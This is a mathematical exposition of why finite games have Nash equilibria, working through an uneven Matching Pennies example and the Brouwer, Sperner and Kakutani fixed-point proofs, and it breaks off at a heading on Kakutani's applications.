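# Existence of Nash equilibria by fixed-point theorems, and its use in models of agents that predict one another

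## Games, randomised strategies and fixed points

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, John Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise. The standard proofs use fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that functions meeting certain conditions map some point to itself. These theorems are also used to study agents that predict one another. If one agent's forecast of a second depends on the second's forecast of the first, it isn't obvious that both forecasts can be right, and a fixed-point theorem is one way to show that they can.

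### Players, strategies and best replies

A *finite game* has $n$ players. Player $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of actions and a payoff function $u_i$, which assigns a number to every combination of actions, one action per player. Each player chooses without seeing the others' choices and wants to maximise their own average payoff. The players' interests may conflict fully, partly or not at all.

A model in which players choose without seeing each other's choices can still describe chess and poker, where players watch each other's moves and respond, because an "action" can be a complete plan for the whole game. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces this idea to a passing remark by Émile Borel in 1921 and its full development to John von Neumann in 1928. A player loses nothing by settling on a plan before the first move, since the plan can prescribe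 a different move for every situation that might arise. The number of plans grows quickly (ten situations with two possible moves in each give 1,024 plans), but it is finite as long as the numbers of situations and moves are finite.

A *mixed strategy* for player $i$ is a probability distribution $x_i$ over $A_i$, with $x_i(a)$ the probability of action $a$. A *pure strategy* is the special case that puts probability 1 on one action. A *strategy profile* $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists one strategy for each player, and $x_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. The players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the separate probabilities. The *expected payoff* $u_i(x)$ is the average of player $i$'s payoffs, weighted by those products. With two players,

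$$u_1(x) = \sum_{a,b} x_1(a)\,x_2(b)\,u_1(a,b).$$

A strategy $x_i$ is a *best reply* to $x_{-i}$ if no other strategy of player $i$, pure or mixed, has a higher expected payoff against $x_{-i}$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $y_i$,

$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \ge u_i(y_i, x_{-i}).$$

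There are infinitely many alternatives $y_i$, which makes the condition look laborious to check. A small observation in Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, cuts the work down. Hold the others' strategies fixed, and player $i$'s expected payoff is a weighted average of what the separate actions pay:

$$u_i(x) = \sum_a x_i(a)\,u_i(a, x_{-i}).$$

A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the player's actions, so it never exceeds the largest of these payoffs, and it equals the largest only if all the weight is on actions that attain it. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies. To check for equilibrium, it is enough to compare each player's strategy with that player's pure strategies, of which there are finitely many.

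By the same observation, a player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise the player would gain by shifting probability onto the better one. This is the *indifference principle*, the main tool for computing equilibria by hand.

### Matching Pennies, even and uneven

In Matching Pennies, two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin, heads or tails, and then compare. Row takes Column's coin if the faces match, and Column takes Row's if they differ.

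The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose both coins show heads. Column does better by switching to tails, and Row then does better by switching to tails too. Column then does better by switching back to heads, and so does Row after that, which returns both coins to heads. This cycle passes through all four combinations of actions, so in every combination one player gains by switching. If both players toss fair coins, neither can improve, because heads and tails each win half the time against a fair coin. This pair of strategies is the game's only equilibrium.

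The symmetry of that answer makes it hard to see how it comes about, so it helps to use uneven payoffs. Row now gets 3 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

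Checking the four cells again shows that this game has no pure equilibrium either. Write $p$ for the probability that Row plays heads and $q$ for the probability that Column does. Against $q$, Row expects $3q$ from heads and $1-q$ from tails, which are equal when $q = 1/4$. Against $p$, Column expects $1-p$ from heads and $p$ from tails, which are equal when $p = 1/2$. So at $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1/4$ neither player can gain by changing strategy. Row's expected payoff is $3/4$ and Column's is $1/2$.

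No other pair $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium. If $q$ were above $1/4$, Row would play heads for certain and Column would respond with tails, making $q = 0$, a contradiction. If $q$ were below $1/4$, Row would play tails for certain and Column would respond with heads, making $q = 1$, also a contradiction. So $q$ must be $1/4$, which means that Column is mixing. Column mixes only when indifferent between heads and tails, so $p$ must be $1/2$.

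Oddly, each player's payoffs determine the other player's probability. Row's prize of 3 leaves Row's own probability at $1/2$, as in the even game, but changes Column's from $1/2$ to $1/4$. If the prize is some larger number $K$, Row is indifferent when $Kq = 1-q$, so $q = 1/(K+1)$. With a prize of 99, Column plays heads one time in a hundred, and Row still plays heads half the time. Row's expected payoff is $K/(K+1)$, which stays below 1 however large the prize, because Column plays heads correspondingly less often as the prize grows.

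Row's probability $p$ depends only on Column's payoffs, because it appears only in the equation for Column's indifference, which contains no other payoffs. When Row plays $p = 1/2$, Column has no preference between heads and tails, so any $q$ is a best reply. Only $q = 1/4$ gives Row no reason to leave $p = 1/2$, but Column does not choose it in order to keep Row indifferent. The equilibrium exists whether or not a real player would bother to play exactly $1/4$.

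The example has exactly one equilibrium, but other games can have several. Nash listed a game in which two players each get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. It has two pure equilibria, one for each way of matching, and a third in which both players toss fair coins. In the third, each player loses 4.5 on average, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but it doesn't specify how many there are or how well the players do in them.

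### Equilibrium and safe play

It is tempting to read an equilibrium as a pair of safe strategies, each protecting its player against the worst. In one class of games the reading is correct. A two-player game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player wins the other loses, as in ordinary Matching Pennies. There, a Row confined to pure strategies can guarantee no more than $-1$, since Column's coin might always turn out to be the opposite one. A Column confined to pure strategies cannot be sure of holding Row below $+1$. Randomising closes the gap: by tossing a fair coin Row secures 0 on average, and Column by the same means holds Row to 0. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* is the general result. In every finite two-player zero-sum game,

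$$\max_{x_1}\min_{x_2} u_1(x_1,x_2) = \min_{x_2}\max_{x_1} u_1(x_1,x_2).$$

The left side is the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest upper limit that player 2 can impose on player 1's payoff. Nash pointed out that for these games the theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium.

The uneven game is not zero-sum (the payoffs add up to 3 in one cell and to 1 in the others), and its safest strategies do not form an equilibrium. Row's safest strategy is to play heads with probability $1/4$, which yields $3/4$ on average whatever Column does. Column's is a fair coin, which yields $1/2$ on average whatever Row does. Against that fair coin, Row would average $3/2$ from heads and only $1/2$ from tails, and so would switch to always playing heads. Yet the safe strategies guarantee each player the same average payoff as the equilibrium, which is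 a fair reason to wonder why Row would play the equilibrium at all.

According to Myerson, von Neumann's theorem could not extend beyond two players with opposed interests because von Neumann stated it as an equality between the amounts that the two players can guarantee. Mutual best replies, by contrast, can be defined for any number of players and any payoffs.

### Equilibria as fixed points

Four terms from geometry and topology are needed from here on.

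- A *fixed point* of a map $f$ is a point $x$ with $f(x) = x$. Turn a disc about its centre, and the centre stays where it was.
- A map is *continuous* if points that lie close enough together land close together, as when someone stretches a rubber sheet without tearing it.
- A set is *convex* if the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside the set. A disc is convex and a ring is not.
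- A set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is *compact* if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. A disc with its rim is compact. A disc without the rim is not, and nor is an endless line.

The mixed strategies of a player with two actions form a segment, since a single probability describes each of them. With three actions they form a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies, and with four a tetrahedron. The set of all strategy profiles is the product of these shapes, one for each player. In the uneven game it is a square, with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other. Such a set is always compact, and it is convex because averaging two probability distributions gives another. The pure profiles are only the four corners of the square. Randomising adds the rest of the square, so a continuous map can move profiles by small amounts.

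Now take any profile $x$ and let every player reply to it optimally. Let $B(x)$ be the set of all profiles $y$ in which each $y_i$ is a best reply to $x_{-i}$. It has to be a set, because a player may have several best replies. In the 1950 paper Nash described such a $y$ as "countering" $x$, and defined an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself:

$$x \in B(x).$$

A *set-valued map* assigns a set of points to each point, and a fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it.

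In the uneven game, both players are certain to play heads at the corner $(p,q) = (1,1)$. Row's best reply is to stay and Column's is to switch, so the image of this corner under $B$ is the single point $(1,0)$. From there $B$ leads to $(0,0)$, then to $(0,1)$, then back to $(1,1)$, so no corner is a fixed point. At $(1/2, 1/4)$ both players are indifferent, so every profile is a best reply to this one and the image is the entire square. The point therefore lies in its own image, and the uniqueness argument above shows that no other point does.

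This only restates the definition, but it turns a question about incentives into one about the shape of a set and the behaviour of a map, for which general theorems exist. However, Row's only best reply is tails for certain when $q$ is slightly below $1/4$, and heads for certain when $q$ is slightly above. The best reply jumps from one end of the segment to the other, so a theorem about continuous maps with one value at each point doesn't apply to $B$ directly.

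### From von Neumann to Nash

A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer states that every continuous map of a solid ball into itself has a fixed point. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, went through von Neumann's 1928 minimax proof step by step and found no mention of fixed points. Some historians have seen Brouwer's theorem in the proof, and Myerson describes it in fixed-point terms. A modern reader can extract such an argument from it, but on Kjeldsen's evidence these readings are hindsight. Von Neumann first drew the connection in print in 1937, in a paper on a model of an expanding economy. In 1941 the Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps. According to Park (2011), in *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory*, he did so to give simple proofs of von Neumann's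 results. Kakutani's theorem applies to $B$ despite its jumps, and Nash used it in his 1950 note, at the suggestion of the mathematician David Gale. A year later Nash published a second proof, which he thought "a considerable improvement". It replaces $B$ with a continuous map that has the same fixed points, so it needs only Brouwer's theorem.

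## Brouwer's theorem and Nash's proof from gains

In the form that game theorists use, Brouwer's theorem applies to any non-empty, compact, convex set $C$ in finite-dimensional space. If $f$ is a continuous map from $C$ to itself, then $f(x) = x$ for at least one $x$ in $C$. The mixed strategy profiles of a finite game form such a set, so to prove that an equilibrium exists, it is enough to find a continuous map from this set to itself whose fixed points are all equilibria.

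### An interval

The simplest case is a continuous function $f$ from the interval $[0, 1]$ to itself. Let $g(x) = f(x) - x$, which is how far $f$ moves $x$, counted as positive to the right and negative to the left. Both $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ lie in the interval, so $g(0) \ge 0$ and $g(1) \le 0$. Since $g$ is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that $g(x) = 0$ for some $x$ in the interval, and therefore $f(x) = x$. In a picture, the graph of $f$ runs without a break from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal $y = x$.

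On an interval, the displacement $f(x) - x$ is a number, so it can't change continuously from positive to negative without passing through zero. This argument fails in two dimensions because the displacement is then a vector, which can rotate to the opposite direction without ever becoming zero. A proof for the triangle therefore needs another way to show that the displacement is zero somewhere, such as counting labels.

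### Sperner's lemma

Cut a triangle into smaller triangles, so that any two that touch share either a single vertex or a whole edge. Then write 1, 2 or 3 at every vertex, under two rules:

- The three corners of the big triangle get three different labels.
- A vertex on a side of the big triangle gets one of the two labels at the ends of that side.

Vertices inside the big triangle can have any of the three labels. *Sperner's lemma*, which Emanuel Sperner published in 1928, is that the number of small triangles with all three labels is odd. There is therefore at least one such triangle.

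*Sperner’s Lemma and Brouwer’s Fixed-Point Theorem* (Shapiro, 2015) makes the proof easier to follow by treating the big triangle as a house and the small triangles as its rooms. An edge of a small triangle is a door if and only if one end has label 1 and the other has label 2.

We first count the doors in the outside wall. They can only be on the side between corner 1 and corner 2, because each of the other sides lacks one of the two labels. As we walk along that side from corner 1 to corner 2, the label changes at every door and nowhere else. It starts at 1 and ends at 2, so it changes an odd number of times, and the number of outside doors is therefore odd.

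Now count the doors of each room. A room with labels 1, 2 and 3 has one door. A room with labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two. Every other room lacks a 1 or a 2 and has none. If $N$ rooms have all three labels and $M$ rooms have only 1s and 2s, with at least one of each, then adding up the doors room by room gives $N + 2M$. This total counts every inside door twice, since it opens into two rooms, and every outside door once. So

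$$N + 2M = 2 \times (\text{inside doors}) + (\text{outside doors}).$$

The right side is odd, because the number of outside doors is odd. Hence $N$ is odd too, which proves the lemma. (It is also possible to find a room with all three labels by walking in from outside and using no door twice, an idea behind several algorithms for approximating fixed points.)

The same argument works in higher dimensions, one dimension at a time. For a tetrahedron, the rooms are small tetrahedra and the doors are faces with labels 1, 2 and 3. The lemma for triangles shows that the number of outside doors is odd, just as the walk along a side did for the triangle.

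According to *Sperner's lemma, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and cohomology* (2009), Sperner was interested in other theorems of Brouwer's and did not mention the fixed-point theorem in his 1928 paper. The usual derivation of the theorem from Sperner's lemma uses an argument by the Polish mathematicians Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz. Nyman and Su, in *A Borsuk-Ulam Equivalent That Directly Implies Sperner's Lemma*, describe the lemma and the theorem as equivalent, meaning that each can be derived from the other.

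### From labels to a fixed point

To apply the lemma, we describe each point of the triangle by three non-negative coordinates $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ that add up to 1. The corners are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and points near the first corner have a large first coordinate. Let $f$ be a continuous map of the triangle into itself, and write $f_i(x)$ for the $i$-th coordinate of $f(x)$.

Cut the triangle into small triangles. Give each vertex $v$ a label $i$ for which

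$$v_i > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f_i(v) \le v_i.$$

The label of $v$ is the index of a positive coordinate that $f$ does not increase. Such a coordinate always exists, because if $f$ increased every positive coordinate of $v$, those coordinates alone would sum to more than 1 in $f(v)$, which is impossible for a point of the triangle.

This labelling satisfies Sperner's rules. The first corner's only positive coordinate is its first, so its label must be 1. Likewise, the second and third corners get labels 2 and 3. A vertex on the side between the first two corners has third coordinate zero, so it can't get label 3. The same argument applies to the other two sides.

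As an example, let $f$ rotate an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees, so that $f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_3,x_1,x_2)$. Joining the midpoints of the sides cuts the triangle into four. The midpoint $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ goes to $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$, so its first coordinate falls and it can have label 1. By the same reasoning, $(0,1/2,1/2)$ can have label 2 and $(1/2,0,1/2)$ label 3. The middle triangle is then the only small triangle with all three labels. It contains the centre of the large triangle, which is the only fixed point of $f$.

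With other maps, a small triangle that has all three labels need not contain a fixed point. It does have three vertices $p$, $q$ and $r$ with

$$f_1(p) \le p_1, \qquad f_2(q) \le q_2, \qquad f_3(r) \le r_3.$$

If a single point satisfied all three inequalities, it would be a fixed point, because no coordinate of its image would be larger than the point's corresponding coordinate, and since both sets of coordinates add up to 1, none could be smaller either. The three vertices are different points, but a finer subdivision brings them closer together.

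So repeat the construction with ever finer subdivisions, and take one small triangle with all three labels from each. These triangles may jump about from one subdivision to the next. But the big triangle is compact, so some subsequence of them closes in on a single point $z$. The vertices $p$, $q$ and $r$ all converge to $z$ along that subsequence, because the small triangles shrink to nothing. Since $f$ is continuous, the three inequalities survive in the limit:

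$$f_1(z) \le z_1, \qquad f_2(z) \le z_2, \qquad f_3(z) \le z_3.$$

Hence $f(z) = z$, and Brouwer's theorem holds for the triangle.

Shapiro points out that the labelling does not require continuity. Any map of the triangle into itself, even a discontinuous one, produces labels that obey Sperner's rules, and hence small triangles with all three labels. But without continuity, the map could send the vertices of such a triangle to points far apart, however small the triangle, and we could conclude nothing about $z$ from the inequalities. The limit step is also the least informative part of the proof, because compactness guarantees that some subsequence converges but gives no method for finding it.

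Each player has a separate set of probabilities, so the strategy profiles of a game usually do not form a triangle. In the uneven game they form a square. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, extend Brouwer's theorem from the triangle to the square by placing a small copy of the square inside a triangle and stretching it outwards along rays from an interior point until it fills the triangle. This stretching, $h$, and its reverse, $h^{-1}$, are both continuous. If $f$ is a continuous map of the square to itself, then applying $h^{-1}$, $f$ and $h$ in that order gives a continuous map of the triangle to itself. If this combined map leaves a point $t$ in place, then $f$ leaves $h^{-1}(t)$ in place. The same construction works for any number of players and actions, with a higher-dimensional simplex (the general term for a segment, triangle,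 tetrahedron and so on) in place of the triangle.

### Nash's map

Fix a profile $x$ and ask what each player would gain by switching entirely to some action $a$ while the others stay as they are. Nash used the following quantity, with losses counted as zero:

$$g_{i,a}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; u_i(a, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr).$$

Add these gains to the player's current probabilities. The results may add up to more than 1, so divide each by the total:

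$$x_i'(a) = \frac{x_i(a) + g_{i,a}(x)}{1 + \sum_b g_{i,b}(x)}.$$

Doing this for every player at once gives a new profile $x'$, and Nash's map $T$ sends $x$ to $x'$. The map shifts probability from the other actions to those that would give the player a higher payoff than their current average.

Take the corner $(p,q) = (1,1)$ of the uneven game, where both players are certain to play heads. Row gets 3, the most that the game offers, and has no gains. Column gets 0 but would get 1 from tails, a gain of 1. Column's probability of heads goes from 1 to

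$$\frac{1 + 0}{1 + 1} = \frac12,$$

so $T$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(1,1/2)$. There Row still prefers heads, which now pays $3/2$ against $1/2$ for tails. Column averages $1/2$ and would get 1 from tails, a gain of $1/2$, so the probability of heads becomes $(1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3$. The next profile is $(1,1/3)$.

At the equilibrium $(1/2, 1/4)$ both players are indifferent, so neither has any gains and $T$ leaves the profile where it is.

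Brouwer's theorem applies to $T$ if the map sends profiles to profiles and is continuous. The new numbers are never negative, and for each player they add up to 1 because their numerators add up to the denominator, which is 1 plus the sum of that player's gains. The map is continuous because expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and fixed payoffs, so they vary continuously with the probabilities. Replacing negative numbers by zero preserves continuity, and so does the division, since the denominator is at least 1.

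The uneven game shows how $T$ avoids the jumps of the best-reply map $B$. Substituting its payoffs, Row's gains are

$$\max\bigl(0,\,(1-p)(4q-1)\bigr) \text{ from heads}, \qquad \max\bigl(0,\,p(1-4q)\bigr) \text{ from tails}.$$

Row's best reply jumps at $q = 1/4$, but both gains shrink to zero as $q$ approaches $1/4$ from either side. An action whose payoff is only slightly above the average becomes only slightly more probable.

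### Why the fixed points are exactly the equilibria

Every equilibrium is a fixed point of $T$. In an equilibrium, no action gives a player a higher payoff than the player's current strategy does, so every gain is zero and $T$ leaves the strategies unchanged.

For the other direction, suppose that $T$ leaves $x$ in place, and consider any player $i$. The player's expected payoff is a weighted average of what the actions in use pay, that is, the actions with positive probability. They can't all pay more than their own average. So there is an action $a$ in use that pays no more than $u_i(x)$, and its gain is zero. The formula for $T$ then reduces to

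$$x_i(a) = \frac{x_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_{i,b}(x)}.$$

Because $x_i(a)$ is positive, dividing by it gives $1 + \sum_b g_{i,b}(x) = 1$. The gains therefore add up to zero, and since none is negative, each is zero. So no action gives player $i$ a higher payoff than the current strategy. The same holds for every player, so $x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point of $T$, which is an equilibrium by this argument. Every finite game therefore has an equilibrium.

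Daskalakis and Liu (2010), in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, give the key step in a form that may be easier to picture. If some action pays a player more than the average, then some action the player uses must pay less than the average. The better action's gain makes the denominator larger than 1. The worse action has no gain to add to its numerator, so its probability falls and the profile changes.

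Because Nash's map $T$ adds the gains to the probabilities, an action with probability zero receives some as soon as it would give the player more than they currently get. Suppose instead that a map multiplied each probability by 1 plus the action's payoff and then divided by the total. With the payoffs of the uneven game, this map is also continuous and shifts weight towards better actions, but it can't bring in an action that has probability zero. At each corner of the square, both players would keep the one action they have, so all four corners would be fixed points, although none is an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem would still guarantee a fixed point, but it might be one of those corners.

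Nash also used the map $T$ to prove that symmetric equilibria exist. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling of players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged, and a profile is *symmetric* if every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged. The definition of $T$ depends only on payoffs and probabilities, not on the names of players or actions, so $T$ sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a non-empty, compact and convex set, and Brouwer's theorem applied to that set gives a symmetric equilibrium. A game whose players are interchangeable therefore has an equilibrium in which all of them use the same strategy. In ordinary Matching Pennies, swapping heads and tails for both players is a symmetry, and it leaves a profile unchanged only if both players choose heads with probability $1/2$. Nash's result therefore identifies the equilibrium of that game without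 any calculation. The uneven game lacks this symmetry, because swapping heads and tails would move Row's prize of 3 to a different cell.

### Repeating the map

The map $T$ resembles learning, in that players shift towards actions that would have given them a higher payoff. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that $T$ leaves some profile unchanged, but not that players who keep adjusting this way will reach an equilibrium. The theorem would still hold if play starting from every other profile kept changing forever.

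The uneven game is a case in point. The table follows the profile from $(1,1)$, with later values rounded to two decimals.

| Applications of $T$ | $p$ (Row plays heads) | $q$ (Column plays heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

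After three steps Column plays heads with exactly the equilibrium probability, $1/4$, but Row is still certain to play heads, so Column keeps moving towards tails. Row starts moving towards tails only when $q$ has fallen below $1/4$. By the eighth step $p$ has fallen below $1/2$, and Column starts moving back towards heads. The profile circles the equilibrium, and after 24 steps it is almost back where it was after 11.

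Starting closer doesn't help. Write $p = 1/2 + s$ and $q = 1/4 + t$, where $s$ and $t$ are small, and ignore terms that are much smaller still. One application of $T$ then changes $s$ to $s + t$. It changes $t$ to $t - s/8$ if $s$ is positive and to $t - 9s/8$ if $s$ is negative. To measure the distance from equilibrium, let

$$D = t^2 + \tfrac18 s^2 \ \text{ for } s \ge 0, \qquad D = t^2 + \tfrac98 s^2 \ \text{ for } s < 0.$$

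Substituting the new values of $s$ and $t$ shows that $D$ grows by a factor of at least $9/8$ at every step. Every other profile near the equilibrium therefore moves away from it, which makes the equilibrium an unstable fixed point.

The effect of applying $T$ again and again differs between games. *Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) studied games with two players and two actions each and found three types of behaviour, which *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, 2008) describes. The dynamics are trivial where a player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second type, which includes Matching Pennies, has "elliptic" dynamics, meaning motion that turns around a point. The third has "hyperbolic" dynamics, in which a point attracts along some directions and repels along others. It includes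 Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

$T$ also should not be read as a theory of how players adjust because the size of each step depends on the units of payoff. The formula adds gains, which are measured in those units, to probabilities. If every payoff is expressed in cents instead of dollars, the gains become a hundred times larger and the profile follows a different path. The equilibria stay the same, because a gain that is zero in dollars is zero in cents. Nash needed only a map whose fixed points are the equilibria, so the path does not matter for his proof.

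For some games, no continuous map both has the equilibria as its fixed points and leads to them from every starting point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers all rules that determine the players' next profile continuously from the current one, without chance or memory of earlier play. In one variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, every such rule fails from some starting points, because the players cycle, settle on a profile that is not an equilibrium, or move away from one that is. This game is degenerate in that its equilibria form a closed loop, and the paper constructs a rule that works for games without such degeneracies. But it also shows that for a whole range of games near the degenerate one, no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. With payoffs between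 0 and 1, the failure persists even when the allowed gain is about 0.09. The result does not cover rules that use chance, some of which reach approximate equilibria with probability 1.

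## Kakutani's theorem and the proof from best replies

Nash's earlier proof, from 1950, uses the best-reply map $B$ itself, despite its jumps, instead of the gradual adjustments of $T$. This works because the player is indifferent at a jump. Every mixture is then a best reply, so the set of best replies contains both ends of the jump and everything between them.

### Two graphs that cross

In the uneven game, Row's best replies depend only on $q$, the probability that Column plays heads, and Column's depend only on $p$, the probability that Row does:

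$$B_1(q)=\begin{cases}\{0\} & \text{if } q<1/4\\ [0,1] & \text{if } q=1/4\\ \{1\} & \text{if } q>1/4\end{cases}\qquad B_2(p)=\begin{cases}\{1\} & \text{if } p<1/2\\ [0,1] & \text{if } p=1/2\\ \{0\} & \text{if } p>1/2\end{cases}$$

The members of these sets are probabilities of heads, so $\{0\}$ means tails for certain. Plotted against $q$, the graph of $B_1$ stays at 0 until $q = 1/4$, rises vertically to 1 and remains there. Plotted against $p$, the graph of $B_2$ stays at 1 until $p = 1/2$, drops vertically to 0 and remains there.

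We can compare the two graphs by drawing them in one square, with $p$ on the horizontal axis and $q$ on the vertical. This swaps the axes of Row's graph, so its vertical segment becomes horizontal. Row's graph now goes up the left side of the square to height $1/4$, crosses to the right side at that height, and continues up to the top. Column's graph runs along the top from the left corner to the midpoint, drops straight to the bottom, and runs along it to the right corner. The graphs cross only at $(1/2, 1/4)$. At a crossing, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so this point is the equilibrium.

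Without the two segments, the graphs would have no point in common. Row's would consist of the lowest quarter of the left side and the upper three quarters of the right side, and Column's would consist of the left half of the top and the right half of the bottom. Restoring only Row's segment doesn't help, because it crosses the square at height $1/4$, where Column's graph would have no points. Having each player break ties by a fixed rule, such as "if indifferent, play heads", generally doesn't help either, because the graphs then cross only if the rule happens to give exactly $1/2$ for Row and $1/4$ for Column.

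### Kakutani's theorem

Let $C$ be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let $\Phi$ be a set-valued map that assigns to each point $x$ of $C$ a subset $\Phi(x)$ of $C$. Suppose that:

- $\Phi(x)$ is non-empty for every $x$;
- $\Phi(x)$ is convex for every $x$;
- $\Phi$ has a *closed graph*: if $x_k \to x$ and $y_k \to y$, and $y_k \in \Phi(x_k)$ for every $k$, then $y \in \Phi(x)$.

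Then there is a point $x$ in $C$ with $x \in \Phi(x)$.

Kakutani (1941) proved this in a three-page paper, *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*. The graph of $\Phi$ is the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ with $y \in \Phi(x)$, and it is closed if it contains its own boundary. Kakutani called a map with a closed graph "upper semi-continuous". If every $\Phi(x)$ is a single point, this condition amounts to ordinary continuity, so Brouwer's theorem is a special case.

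A map with a closed graph can still jump, but the image at the jump must include the limits from all sides. Row's best reply is $p = 0$ when $q$ is just below $1/4$ and $p = 1$ when $q$ is just above it, so a closed graph requires the image at $q = 1/4$ to contain both 0 and 1. Convexity then requires the image to contain everything between them, which gives the graph the segment that makes the crossing possible.

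### Deriving it from Brouwer's theorem

Kakutani's idea was to approximate $\Phi$ by ordinary continuous functions, find a fixed point of each by Brouwer's theorem, and take a limit. An example on an interval shows how this works. Suppose that Column replies optimally to $p$, and that Row then replies optimally to Column. Let $\Phi(p)$ be the set of probabilities that Row may end up with. If $p$ is below $1/2$, Column plays heads and so does Row. If $p$ is above $1/2$, both play tails. At $p = 1/2$ Column may do anything, including playing heads with probability exactly $1/4$, so Row may do anything too. Hence

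$$\Phi(p)=\{1\}\ \text{ if } p<\tfrac12,\qquad \Phi(\tfrac12)=[0,1],\qquad \Phi(p)=\{0\}\ \text{ if } p>\tfrac12.$$

We cut the interval into $N$ equal parts, with $N$ even, choose one member of the image at each division point, and join the chosen values by straight lines. The image has more than one member only at $p = 1/2$, where we choose 1. The resulting function equals 1 up to $p = 1/2$, falls to 0 over the next $1/N$ and stays at 0. It is continuous, so it has a fixed point, which is $2/3$ for $N = 2$, $3/5$ for $N = 4$ and $5/9$ for $N = 8$. None of these is a fixed point of $\Phi$, because the image at each of them is $\{0\}$, but as $N$ grows they converge to $1/2$, which is a fixed point of $\Phi$.

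Let $\Phi$ be any map on a triangle that meets Kakutani's conditions. Kakutani divided the triangle by *barycentric subdivision*. He joined its centre to its corners and to the midpoints of its sides, which gives six smaller triangles, and then did the same to each of those. Enough repetitions make the pieces as small as we like (Border's lecture notes, *Fixed point theory*).

At every vertex $v$ of the $n$-th subdivision, choose some point of $\Phi(v)$. Such a point exists because the images are non-empty. Every other point of a small triangle is a weighted average of its three corners, so send it to the same weighted average of the three chosen points. This defines a continuous function $f_n$ from the large triangle to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, $f_n$ has a fixed point $x_n$. Let $v_n^1, v_n^2, v_n^3$ be the corners of a small triangle that contains $x_n$, let $y_n^1, y_n^2, y_n^3$ be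 the points chosen at those corners, and let $\lambda_n^1, \lambda_n^2, \lambda_n^3$ be the weights. Then

$$x_n=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\lambda_n^i v_n^i=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\lambda_n^i y_n^i,\qquad y_n^i\in\Phi(v_n^i).$$

The left equation locates $x_n$ in its small triangle, and the right one holds because $f_n$ leaves $x_n$ in place.

All these points lie in the large triangle and all the weights lie between 0 and 1, so compactness gives a subsequence along which everything converges: $x_n$ to some $x$, each $y_n^i$ to some $y^i$, and each $\lambda_n^i$ to some $\lambda^i$. The small triangles shrink to nothing, so their corners $v_n^i$ also converge to $x$. Because the graph is closed, each $y^i$ belongs to $\Phi(x)$. The limit of the right equation is

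$$x=\lambda^1y^1+\lambda^2y^2+\lambda^3y^3,$$

which makes $x$ a weighted average of points in $\Phi(x)$. Since $\Phi(x)$ is convex, $x$ itself belongs to $\Phi(x)$, which proves the theorem for the triangle. The argument is the same for a simplex of any dimension, with more corners.

In the interval example, the fixed point of the approximating function lies between the division points $1/2$ and $1/2 + 1/N$, where the chosen values are 1 and 0. As $N$ grows, both weights tend to $1/2$, and the limiting equation is $\tfrac12=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0$.

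The profiles of the uneven game form a square, so the proof needs one more step. Stretching the square into a triangle was enough for Brouwer's theorem, but it can bend straight lines, so a convex image might not stay convex. Kakutani instead placed the convex set $C$ inside a larger simplex and used a continuous map $r$ that sends the simplex onto $C$ and leaves every point of $C$ in place. Border uses the map that sends each point to the nearest point of $C$. The map that assigns $\Phi(r(x))$ to each $x$ in the simplex still meets all the conditions, so it has a fixed point $x$. All its images lie inside $C$, so $x$ does too. Therefore $r(x) = x$, and $x \in \Phi(x)$.

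### What Kakutani used it for

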